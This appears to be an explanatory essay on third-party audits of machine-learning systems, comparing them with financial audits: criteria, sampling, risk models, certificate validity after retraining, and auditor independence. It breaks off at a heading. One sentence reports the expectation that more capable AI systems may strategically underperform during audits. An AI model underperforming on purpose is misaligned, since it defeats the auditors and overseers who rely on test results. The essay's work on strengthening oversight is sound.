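# Third-party audits of machine-learning systems: common procedures, independent auditors, and what a certificate covers after the system changes

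## What an audit or certificate says about a machine-learning system

In a third-party audit of a machine-learning system, someone other than the system's maker compares evidence about it with stated requirements and reports the result. Machine-learning systems, such as email filters, chatbots and programs that score loan applications, are software whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns found in data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Governments, buyers and developers increasingly want outsiders to vouch for these systems, because few of the people who depend on them can inspect them. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights organisation, describes a wide range of current proposals. The proposals include independent audits of particular uses, certification of models against specific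 claims by private organisations, government approval of AI systems before release, and placing outsiders inside AI companies.

In all of these schemes, auditors have no agreed procedure for machine-learning systems, and the systems keep changing after the audit. Can auditors follow a common procedure and stay independent of the companies they judge? And what does a past result still prove once the system or its use has changed?

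### The parts of an audit

An audit has six parts: a claim, criteria, evidence, an auditor, a conclusion and a reader who relies on it. Suppose a vendor sells employers a tool that scores job applications between 0 and 1 and shortlists every applicant above a cut-off. The vendor claims that the tool treats men and women alike, and an employer who wants this checked can ask for an audit. The criteria are the written requirements that turn "alike" into something an auditor can test, such as a limit on the gap between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. The evidence might include records of past decisions, internal documents and the tool's responses to test applications. The auditor weighs the evidence against the criteria and reaches a conclusion. The reader is the employer, who relies on that conclusion and usually never sees the evidence.

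Accountants have a very similar list. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the profession's international framework, lists five elements: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, identifies the three parties as the practitioner, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, so a report that a vendor commissions only for its own use is advice rather than assurance.

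Assurance is the degree of confidence an auditor intends the reader to take from the conclusion. For historical financial information, accountants call the work an audit when the assurance is "reasonable" and a review when it is only "limited", as MIA notes. People who assess algorithms have no such settled terms. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators, uses "audit" for any assessment of an algorithmic system, from reading governance policies to examining data and models, even if the company's own staff do it. A vendor who advertises an "audited" tool may therefore mean very little by it.

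*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. An auditor of the hiring tool may do both, verifying that the vendor removed names from the applications and evaluating how the tool then treats women.

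Sources differ on which auditors count as "third-party". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies share, uses the term only for work by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A consultant whom the vendor controls does first-party work, even if they belong to another firm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hired them and "third-party" only if the organisation did not. Under that definition, most audits in which the maker chooses and pays the auditor would not count as third-party.

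### Test result, opinion, certificate, licence

An assessment of the hiring tool can have four outcomes, and a buyer who confuses them will trust the tool too much or too little.

A test result is a measurement, such as the finding that a tool shortlisted 30% of the women in a test set. ISO/IEC define testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. That definition doesn't include judging the result, and whether 30% is acceptable depends on a requirement that someone has to set.

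An audit opinion is the auditor's judgement of how far the tool meets the criteria. The auditor may base it on documents, interviews and several test results. The opinion can be unfavourable to the vendor.

A certificate is a formal statement that a system has met specified criteria, usually with a scope and an expiry date. The scope specifies which system, version, use, organisation and period the certificate covers. Under ISO/IEC standards, the issuing body can suspend a certificate, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it, and the certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. An accreditation body may formally recognise that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but this recognition does not cover any particular system.

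A licence is permission. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the closely related term "approval" as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions. An authority can grant that permission because requirements were fulfilled or merely because procedures were completed, so a licence does not always imply that anyone measured anything. A system can easily have one of the four without the others. A hiring tool may do well in a test, fail its audit because the vendor kept no records, and still be legal to sell because no law requires a licence.

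### Why one procedure is hard to fix

An auditor can, in principle, read the rules of ordinary rule-based software. A learned system's rules cannot be read in that way, and knowing how the developers made the system does not settle how it behaves, so the auditor has to observe how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm, and that these models may differ substantially in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Two models with the same training procedure, or with the same architecture, can also differ.

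An auditor has to estimate a hiring tool's shortlisting rate from a sample. Suppose the auditor gives the tool 200 applications from qualified women and it shortlists 60, or 30%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 36%. With 2,000 applications and the same percentage, the range narrows to roughly 28% to 32%. Suppose also that the tool must shortlist at least 35% to comply. One auditor presumes that the tool complies and looks for strong evidence against it. A tool with a true rate of exactly 35% would shortlist 60 or fewer in about 8 out of 100 samples of 200. This is above the customary threshold of 5 in 100, so the auditor passes the tool. Another auditor presumes that the tool does not comply unless the evidence shows that it does, and fails it on the same 200 applications.

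Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test partly for this reason. The null hypothesis is the assumption that stands unless the data overturn it. Like a legal presumption, it puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. The auditor's threshold for rejecting it controls how often the test raises a false alarm or misses a real fault. Two auditors can use the same dataset and formula and still disagree if nobody has set the presumption, threshold and sample size beforehand.

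Audits may also use different formulas. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) count more than 20 ways of measuring the quality of a machine-learning system, many of which contradict one another, and find the same problem with measures of fairness. If an auditor adopts the developer's measure, the audit will miss whatever that measure misses. An auditor who designs new tests may catch those problems, but Benbouzid and colleagues concede that such audits are harder to compare. I doubt that any procedure avoids this trade-off entirely.

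DRCF concluded that without agreed standards an audit can provide only advice, not assurance. That is perhaps too strong, because a test with a published method gives the reader some information even if no other auditor uses it. But the reader cannot compare the result with a competitor's, or tell whether the auditor picked the measure that made the client look best.

How a system is used matters as much as its code. The DRCF stresses that regulators care about the whole process around an algorithm, including any human review before the final decision. Two employers might use the same software to score job applications, one having recruiters read every application and treat the score as a hint, the other automatically rejecting everyone below a cut-off. A fault that recruiters catch at the first firm could lead the second to reject people it would otherwise have hired.

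### What the auditor can see

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the learned numbers), and the trained model itself. The most limited form of access to the trained model is black-box access, in which the auditor submits inputs and sees only the outputs. They liken this to crash-testing a car. With access to the weights, the learned numbers that determine the outputs, the auditor could also inspect every component.

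They argue that black-box access should be the minimum, since it yields evidence about the actual model. It also makes audits more uniform, because the same test works on any model with the same kinds of input and output. Black-box access cannot show what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully. Cen and Alur go further and claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which seems optimistic. Benbouzid and colleagues observe that tests can mislead if they use artificial data or a system closed off from ordinary inputs. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems will be more likely to underperform strategically.

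Deeper access is sometimes impossible because of where a system is in its life cycle. Benbouzid and colleagues tried their procedure on two real systems. One, close to market, recommended settings for a safety component to engineers, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. The other was the vision module of a care robot still in research, and its relevant data and models were not yet accessible. They suggest marking for readers which stages of the life cycle the auditor examined.

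### Retraining, update, new deployment context

Suppose a vendor retrains its hiring tool on newer applications a year after the tool passed its audit. Retraining means training a model again on new or additional data, which changes its parameters. Any applicant's score may therefore change, even though the tool's purpose and the surrounding software stay the same. Retraining can also affect behaviour well outside the subject of the new data. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a paper on certifying the limits of a model's changes, cites earlier findings that retraining on a narrow subject can erode a model's safety training or cause broad misbehaviour, and that repeated retraining can make a model lose skills. Much of this evidence comes from large language models, so it applies less directly to a simple scoring model.

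The vendor next replaces the language model that reads the applications with a newer one from an outside supplier. This is an update, meaning any change to a system in service, including a new model version, prompt (the standing instructions to a language model), tool, filter or setting. Putting a retrained model into service is also an update, but an update can happen without the vendor training anything or choosing the change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) starts from the fact that the supplier makes the change and the organisation using the model bears the consequences. It concludes that the organisation has to audit continuously because it cannot rely on a single certification.

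*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how a certificate can stop matching the model behind a service without any declared change to the system. A similar mismatch can occur when a second company hosts an openly released model under the same name, because that company's configuration may differ from the one the auditor examined. Auditors who cannot tell whether the model is still the same must either re-audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system.

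*Where Did the Update Go?* argues that a useful update should change decisions, so an old audit result cannot be extended to the new model by requiring the two models to agree on nearly every application. The paper instead proposes committing, before training, to a region where decisions may change, and testing for agreement only outside it. For example, the vendor of the hiring tool might declare that the new version will change scores only for nursing posts, and an auditor could then check that results for all other posts are unchanged.

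Finally, the employer starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion. The model's parameters and code are the same, but its deployment context has changed, meaning the purpose, users, population and surrounding systems with which it is used. Employees differ from applicants, their files contain different information, and the old criteria may not make sense for them. Benbouzid and colleagues list a move to a new social context, along with accumulating complaints, among the events that should trigger another audit. The EU AI Act follows a similar logic. Cen and Alur note that it requires a conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements, before release and again after a "substantial modification".

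### A moment, a past period, the future

What the old result still proves depends on the time it refers to. "On 1 March, version 3 shortlisted 30% of the women in the test set" describes a single moment. "From January to December, the tool's shortlisting met the criteria" describes a past period, and an auditor needs records from every version in service that year to support it. "The tool meets the criteria", on a certificate valid for three more years, is in effect a statement about the future.

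Retraining the tool in April leaves the March figure and the finding about the past year true, but it removes the reader's reason for thinking that the tool still behaves that way. Readers usually want to know whether it does. An employer buying a hiring tool, for example, plans to use it next year.

ISO/IEC distinguish verification from validation. Verification confirms that claims about past events or results already obtained are true. Validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, which is a much weaker standard. Cen and Alur recommend prospective audits, in which the auditor tests the system before deployment or on situations that have not yet arisen. These audits provide the best evidence about the future that anyone can collect in advance, but that evidence still comes from the model as it was on the day of the test. To apply the results to the following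 year, the reader must also assume that the system and its use will stay the same, or that somebody will notice if they change. Even the first day of service can depend on this assumption, since some auditors examine a model before release and certify a public version they have not yet seen.

An expiry date is a crude limit on how long people rely on that premise. Surveillance, ISO/IEC's term for systematically repeating an assessment to keep a statement valid, is better if the repeat visits come faster than the changes. Brundage and colleagues think that for the most capable AI systems they often will not, because a conclusion that was accurate at the time can mislead within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once an important one fails. Slow-moving matters such as a company's governance would get periodic deep reviews, new releases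 and serious incidents would trigger extra ones, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest. The weak point is detecting changes, since a condition such as "valid for this model only" is of little use if nobody can tell which model is running. Researchers have begun to build statistical tests for that. For the hiring tool, such a finding would specify version 3, the language model inside it, the cut-off, outside applicants as the population, and a recruiter who reads each file before anyone is turned down. Retraining, the new language model and the move to promotions would each end its validity.

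## The financial audit: common procedures and an opinion about a past period

Financial auditors also work on something that keeps changing. A company goes on selling, borrowing and hiring after its auditor has left, so the auditor gives an opinion only on a period that has ended. Auditors follow shared rules so that readers can compare one company's audit with another's.

### Two sets of rules

Suppose a software company receives $300,000 in January for a three-year subscription. Its managers may want to report the whole sum as this year's revenue, but accounting rules let them report only the $100,000 the company earns this year. Auditors use these rules as the criteria for a financial audit. American listed companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and companies in many other countries follow the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS).

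A separate set of rules, the auditing standards, governs how the auditor checks whether the company got it right. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets the standards for those audits. Two auditors who examine the software company therefore agree in advance on what counts as the right revenue figure and roughly how to look for errors.

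An auditor breaks each important figure into assertions, the claims that managers make by publishing it. If a balance sheet shows $2 million owed by customers, the managers are claiming, among other things, that the debts exist, that the list of debts is complete and that the customers will probably pay. Each claim needs its own evidence. Writing to the customers on the list is a good way to check that their debts exist, but the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, warns that the letters cannot reveal debts that the company left off the list.

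Auditors look for material misstatements, meaning those large or serious enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. Many start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, but under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* they also consider how much the item matters to that particular business and how many other figures the error affects. For each account, the auditor then sets a "tolerable misstatement", the largest error it could contain without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong once errors elsewhere are added.

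The audit team records its tests and reasoning in working papers. According to a 2026 guide from CalCPA, California's society of certified public accountants, these papers must let an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the job understand what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. An inspector can then check the audit without repeating it.

Common rules make audits comparable but not identical, because two competent auditors can still set materiality differently or choose different samples. In the PCAOB's *In the Arena*, a speech to accounting academics, a board member concedes that audit quality has no universally accepted definition, even after decades of discussion.

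### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the auditor obtains "reasonable assurance" by reducing that risk to an appropriately low level. Auditors often write it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone a claim is to material misstatement before considering the company's safeguards. For example, the value of a half-finished building is easier to get wrong than the cash in a bank account. Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks will fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's tests will miss it too. The auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, since both depend on the company, but can lower detection risk by testing more.

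Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and rates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Before any testing, the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Detection risk, the chance that the auditor's tests miss such a misstatement, can then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%.

This affects how many invoices the auditor must sample. Suppose each invoice is either right or wrong, and the auditor will tolerate at most 5% wrong. If exactly 5% are wrong, a random sample of n invoices contains no wrong ones with probability 0.95 to the power n. The auditor needs that probability to be 12.5% or lower, so they must check at least 41 invoices and find no errors. The table shows how the required sample size changes with the company's controls.

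| Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Invoices needed, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31.25% | 23 |
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 41 |
| 80% | 100% | 6.25% | 55 |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |

In the PCAOB's example of testing a company's controls, if the auditor finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true failure rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more failures, that risk may be too high.

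Real audits combine several tests. The auditor might first compare the revenue figure with shipping volumes and last year's sales. If that comparison would miss 30% of material misstatements, the sample in the 12.5% case can have a higher chance of missing them, 0.125 ÷ 0.3 or about 42%, so 18 invoices are enough.

The percentages are judgements, and the PCAOB warns that the model is not a mathematical formula covering every factor. An auditor who rates control risk at 20% instead of 50% cuts the sample from 41 to 23, so a generous rating saves work. To discourage this, the standards require auditors to gather evidence from tests of the controls before relying on them. The model is widely used. *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, from the Tennessee accountants' society (TSCPA), describes the same multiplication of inherent and control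 risk in a newer American standard, which its drafters based on the international one.

An auditor who finds errors in a sample has to estimate the errors outside it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items. Dividing by one-twentieth gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the account would have a serious problem even after the company corrected the $3,000 that the auditor found. Even a projection slightly below $50,000 could be too high, because the true error may be larger than the estimate.

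### Four forms of opinion

An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are presented fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. According to the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor can give one only after an audit that followed the board's standards.

A qualified opinion means the accounts are fair except for a stated matter, such as certain lease obligations left off the balance sheet. The auditor explains the matter in a separate paragraph and, where practicable, gives its effect on property, debt and earnings. The PCAOB does not allow softer phrases such as "subject to", because readers may not realise the auditor is making an exception.

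If the accounts as a whole are not fair, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who could not get enough evidence may instead issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor expresses no opinion. If the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily issue a disclaimer, so a company cannot easily turn a bad opinion into a good one by withholding records.

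### A period that has closed

In a typical report, the auditor gives an opinion on the balance sheet as of 31 December and on the income and cash flows for the year ending that day. If the company loses its largest customer the following April, the opinion is still correct. Readers must wait for the next audit for an opinion on the new year. US law has required annual audits of listed companies since the 1930s.

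Some figures in the accounts depend on future events, such as the expected cost of a lawsuit. The PCAOB acknowledges that conclusive evidence of the outcome cannot exist yet. Managers make the estimate, and the auditor judges whether the existing evidence supports their analysis. Auditors must also consider whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating for up to a year after the balance-sheet date. An audit report that mentions no such doubt does not guarantee that the company will survive.

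An auditor usually signs the report weeks or months after the year ends. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2801*, the auditor has to look for important events in between, for instance by reading interim accounts and board minutes, questioning executives and contacting the company's lawyers. Suppose a customer who owed the company money in December goes bankrupt in February. If the customer had been in decline for months, the debt was already doubtful in December, and the company should correct the December figures. If the customer was healthy until a fire ruined it in February, the December figures were right, though the company may need to disclose the loss.

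This duty to look ends at the date of the report. Under paragraph 99 of the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, in the version that applied to related engagements until the end of 2016, the practitioner had "no responsibility to keep informed of events" after that date. An auditor who later learns of facts that may have existed on that date and might have changed the report has to follow the procedures in the PCAOB's *AS 2905*. From 15 December 2026, the PCAOB's *AS 2901* will also cover deficiencies in the auditor's own finished work, unless readers have probably stopped relying on the report. The report's presence in the company's latest required filing with the US securities regulator normally counts as evidence that they still rely on it.

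### Auditing the controls

For larger US listed companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, as of the end of the financial year. These controls are the company's safeguards against errors in its accounts, such as a rule that whoever approves payments cannot also add new suppliers. If the auditor finds a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time, the opinion on the controls is adverse even if every figure in the accounts is right. The auditor also warns in the report that controls that work now may become inadequate when conditions change.

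Financial auditors have a rule for software that may have changed. Suppose a program blocks any payment without a matching order. The auditor tests it once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may skip that test after verifying that the program has not changed, provided the company's general controls over program changes, access and operations are still effective. After some time, the auditor has to set a new baseline. The rule works because the program handles the same payment in the same way every time. Applying it to a hiring tool would be riskier, because the applicants can change while the software stays the same.

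Companies often request a SOC 2 report from their software suppliers. An accountant examines the supplier's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often three to twelve months.

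Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool has a rule that nobody can release a new version until someone outside the development team has approved a bias test. A Type 1 auditor would check that the rule was in place and suitable on 30 June. A Type 2 auditor would list every release from January to June and check the approvals. If the vendor released 20 versions and skipped the test for three of them, only the Type 2 audit would be likely to reveal it.

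Retraining does not make the Type 2 finding obsolete, since the rule covers what the vendor does when the model changes. But the finding does not show that the bias test is good, because the vendor could follow its rule perfectly with a poor one. Vendors design their own controls, so two companies with Type 2 reports may have very different safeguards. Some vendors cover the months after the report with a letter from their managers stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked the letter.

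### A version for algorithms

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts the financial audit to automated tools. All six authors work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, so they have practical experience and a commercial interest. In their "criterion audit", somebody first turns the requirements of a law or standard into criteria that an auditor can observe and judge without ambiguity. An independent outsider then decides whether the system meets them. The criteria must be public, auditors need standard training and accreditation, and at least part of the result has to be published.

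The audit has five steps. The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interview to learn how the system works and what the audit should cover. The vendor then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is genuine, perhaps by examining communication logs or watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then writes a report with a finding on each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. Finally, the system receives a certificate of the outcome.

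In this procedure the vendor runs the bias tests, and the auditor judges how well it ran them. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification. They prefer it partly because it is efficient and partly because an auditor who ran the tests would have to judge their own work. Financial audits divide the work similarly, since the company prepares the accounts, but financial auditors also collect evidence that the company does not control, for example by writing to its customers. An auditor who only watches the vendor repeat a calculation on the vendor's data could miss a fault that doesn't show up in that data. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may be a better guard against rubber-stamping, and they allow auditors to combine the two. Combining them seems safer whenever the auditor can get access to the tool.

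They apply the method to New York City's law on hiring tools, with 14 main criteria. Eight cover the statistical comparison of demographic groups, three cover who in the company is accountable, and three cover its assessment of risks. The criteria require the vendor to identify the disadvantaged groups and disclose the gaps, but none limits the size of those gaps. Two auditors could therefore agree that a vendor had met all the criteria even if its tool treated women badly.

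Lam and colleagues also note that AI auditors have no established equivalent of the four opinions. Without one, a simple "pass" may be hard to interpret. The nearest equivalent they describe comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Auditors under the Act conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and its audit rules use accounting's distinction between inherent, control and detection risks.

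ISAE 3000 is a general international standard for accountants who give assurance on something other than financial information. Lam and colleagues note that it requires suitable criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It doesn't set out how a particular kind of model should behave, so an accountant still needs criteria for that. The recent guidance that CalCPA surveys covers auditors' own use of AI in auditing accounts instead.

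### Assertions, misstatements and samples for a model

Suppose the hiring vendor claims that last year version 3 shortlisted equally qualified men and women at rates within three percentage points of each other. An auditor could divide this claim into assertions, much as an accountant would: version 3 made all the decisions in the log, the log includes every applicant, the vendor calculated the rates correctly, and it assigned each decision to the right year. The auditor can test all of these with familiar methods. To check that the log is complete, for example, the auditor would start from the applications that employers received and look for each one in the log, because a sample from the log would never contain a missing applicant.

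The words "equally qualified" are harder to verify. An accountant who doubts a sale can look for the order, the delivery note and the payment, but no document settles whether one nurse was as good a candidate as another, and two reasonable recruiters may disagree.

A material misstatement would be a false claim that matters to the employer's decision. Few employers would care if the true gap were 3.2 points, but most would care if it were 12. A gap of 3 points overall might also matter to them if it came entirely from nursing posts, where it was 20. Accountants also consider both size and context, but they can add up errors from different accounts because all are in money. The auditor of the hiring tool may find a small gap between men and women, frequent mistakes with foreign diplomas and one leaked home address. These have no common unit, so someone has to judge how serious they are together.

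Sampling works well for last year's decisions because they form a closed set, like a year's invoices. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, a textbook copy of a table for auditors, gives upper limits on the true failure rate when a random sample contains no failures. The limit is 2.0% for 150 items, 1.0% for 300 and 0.6% for 500, each with a 5% risk of being wrong. An auditor who accepted no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000 would need a sample of about 30,000 answers with no dangerous ones.

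The limits in the table hold only for applications of the kind the auditor sampled, so they may not hold for next year's. If the vendor starts selling the tool to hospitals, or applicants learn to write for the software, the sample no longer represents the users. In *In the Arena*, the board member also expects AI to let financial auditors test whole populations instead of samples. An auditor of the hiring tool could similarly rerun every application from last year, which would remove the sampling error, but the auditor would still have the problem of deciding who was qualified.

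Auditors can also apply the risk model to machine-learning systems. Inherent risk becomes the chance that a model of this kind treats men and women differently before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the vendor's own testing misses the difference, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it as well. Auditors of models have much less experience to draw on than auditors of accounts, who have long seen which businesses and figures tend to go wrong. A cautious auditor can therefore set both inherent and control risk at 100%. In the invoice example this raised the sample only from 41 to 59, so knowing little about the vendor adds little work when the test is simple. It adds more if the auditor has to repeat the test for every group, type of job and version.

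Multiplying the risks can understate audit risk if the auditor and the vendor use the same test. The PCAOB defines the risk in the auditor's sample as the chance of missing a misstatement that the company's controls have already missed. Suppose the vendor's bias test contains no applications for part-time jobs, and the auditor borrows it. The auditor will then miss any bias against part-time applicants that the vendor missed. With inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, the audit risk for that fault is 40%, however many applications they test.

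After retraining, detection risk returns to 100% until someone tests the new model, because the auditor's sample came from the old one. The assessment of the vendor's controls may still hold if the vendor follows the same procedures and they suit the new kind of change. The accountants' rule on late discoveries also applies. If a researcher shows in May that version 3 had always been biased, last year's opinion may be wrong and the auditor has to reconsider it. If retraining in April caused the bias, last year's opinion stands, and the employer needs a new one for the retrained model. The auditor can tell these cases apart only if someone has kept a copy of version 3.

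The working papers would therefore need to identify the exact version, its settings and every input the auditor used. Inspectors already apply a similar rule to auditors who use machine learning. According to CalCPA, PCAOB inspectors have found firms deficient, whether or not the tool was right, for using AI to flag unusual bookkeeping entries without recording how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they assessed its false alarms.

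### The missing accounting rules

The main objection to comparing AI audits with financial audits is that financial auditors start with existing criteria. Thousands of pages of rules define revenue, debt and profit, and an auditor who finds the $300,000 subscription in a single year's revenue can point to the rule it breaks. No comparable rules define whether a chatbot is safe or a hiring tool is fair, and the available measures of fairness often contradict one another. Lam and colleagues add that companies may try to shape any standard in their own interests. They also mistakenly credit IFRS, which are accounting rules, to the international board that writes auditing standards. AI auditing tends to blur the same distinction between criteria and audit procedures, but an agreed procedure for testing a model would not settle what the model should do.

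One reply is that financial auditing began before it had uniform rules, and AI auditors could likewise learn what to standardise by doing audits. Auditing in the early 20th century was narrower, more mechanical and far less standardised, as the same board member recalls in *In the Arena*. In another speech, the PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, he dates the first published audited accounts of a US public company to 1903, thirty years before Congress passed its first securities law. The delay in setting rules harmed investors in the 1920s, however, because they had few reliable accounts to compare before the 1929 crash.

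A second reply is to start with narrow criteria. An auditor does not need a theory of fairness to check whether a vendor correctly calculated the figures that a particular law requires. Lam and colleagues take this approach, and they acknowledge that if the legal requirements are too narrow, the audit becomes a checklist and may miss the harm that the law was meant to prevent.

*The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, gives a third reply, this one to the claim that AI changes too fast to audit. Bank auditors examine the controls over the system that processes payments, rather than each of the millions of payments made daily. The article recommends that AI auditors likewise examine training objectives, evaluation criteria and the thresholds for restricting outputs. It also argues that developers keep so much secret, including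 model weights and training data, that an auditor today would have to issue a disclaimer.

The second claim is too sweeping. Financial auditors routinely see confidential records without publishing them, so a developer could open its records to an auditor without making them public. Some conclusions also do not require the weights. For example, an auditor can measure a shortlisting rate from outputs alone. But the concern behind the claim is reasonable, because an auditor who lacks essential evidence should say so and give no opinion.

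The bank comparison is more persuasive and answers the complaint about speed, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about criteria. The bank's controls are meant to ensure that each payment goes to the right account in the right amount, and everyone agrees on what "right" means. An auditor could confirm that the hiring vendor tests every new version, has someone independent approve each release and fixes whatever the tests find, but the vendor could still be testing for the wrong thing.

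## Who pays and who checks the auditor

In most audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Even an auditor with good criteria and a good procedure may hesitate to report a serious fault, because the company can hire someone else next year. Auditor independence means freedom from financial, employment or advisory ties that could bias the auditor's judgement. American lawmakers wrote detailed rules to protect it after a very public failure.

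### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting. In *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a member of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) recalls that Enron paid Andersen large fees for auditing and even larger fees for other work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which surveys what AI auditors can learn from audits in other fields, reports a widely held view that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, contributed to the reckless accounting.

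An Andersen partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have risked both incomes. An observer whom the board member quotes said the audit team ignored accounting problems, silently accepted them or argued for the client's schemes. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards.

At the time, American auditors largely policed themselves. When a Senate committee was considering compulsory audits in 1933, a senator asked Colonel Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, who would audit the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience." In the 1970s, the profession added a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another, which was still in place when Enron failed.

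A company can also look for an auditor who will give the conclusion it wants, which is called opinion shopping. Even if nobody lies, more lenient auditors will tend to keep more clients. Raji and colleagues cite studies of compulsory vehicle inspections in which car owners chose lenient inspectors and were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car.

Vague criteria make opinion shopping easier. The vendor of the hiring tool could ask three auditors which measure of fairness they use, then hire the one whose measure favours the tool. All three could be honest, and the employer who reads the report would not know about the other two.

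### The Sarbanes-Oxley remedies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Its main remedies each answer a different threat to the auditor's judgement.

| Remedy | How it works | Threat it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public overseer | The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies | Nobody outside the profession checks their work |
| Banned services | A firm may not keep the books, design the accounting systems or run the internal audit of a company it audits | Fear of losing consulting income, and auditors judging their own work |
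| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the audit after five years | Familiarity with the client |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive or a top finance executive worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year | Hope of a job with the client, and loyalty to former colleagues |
| Independent audit committee | Directors who take no other fees from the company hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers choosing who examines them |

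The company still pays for its own audit. The audit committee makes it harder for managers to punish an auditor, but the committee is part of the company's own board and may also prefer an audit that reports no problems.

The evidence for banning auditors from selling other services to the clients they audit is fairly good. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did worse audits for clients willing to buy other services from them in future. Vehicle testing stations with more to sell also passed more cars that exceeded the emissions limits. But another study found that such sales opportunities had no effect on the quality of the expert reports that accountants write for takeover targets.

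### Partner rotation and firm rotation

A new partner may notice what the previous one had stopped questioning, but also has to learn the business. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, rotating the lead partner brought relatively few benefits, though companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after the change. These corrections are some evidence that new partners take a fresh look. Other researchers find a trade-off between the bias and the expertise that come with familiarity.

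The evidence that familiarity causes leniency is stronger outside accounting. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. In food safety, frequent contact may improve inspectors' expertise but can also make social pressure and bribery more likely.

Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator, the SEC, testified in favour of going further and making companies change their whole audit firm at intervals, but Congress did not adopt this. Changing only the partner leaves the firm's commercial interest intact, since the new partner works for the same firm and would also be blamed for losing the client. Changing the firm would weaken that interest but lose more knowledge of the client. Audits of complicated AI systems would involve the same trade-off, and a new firm might need weeks to learn how a system's models, filters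 and data fit together.

### What the inspectors find

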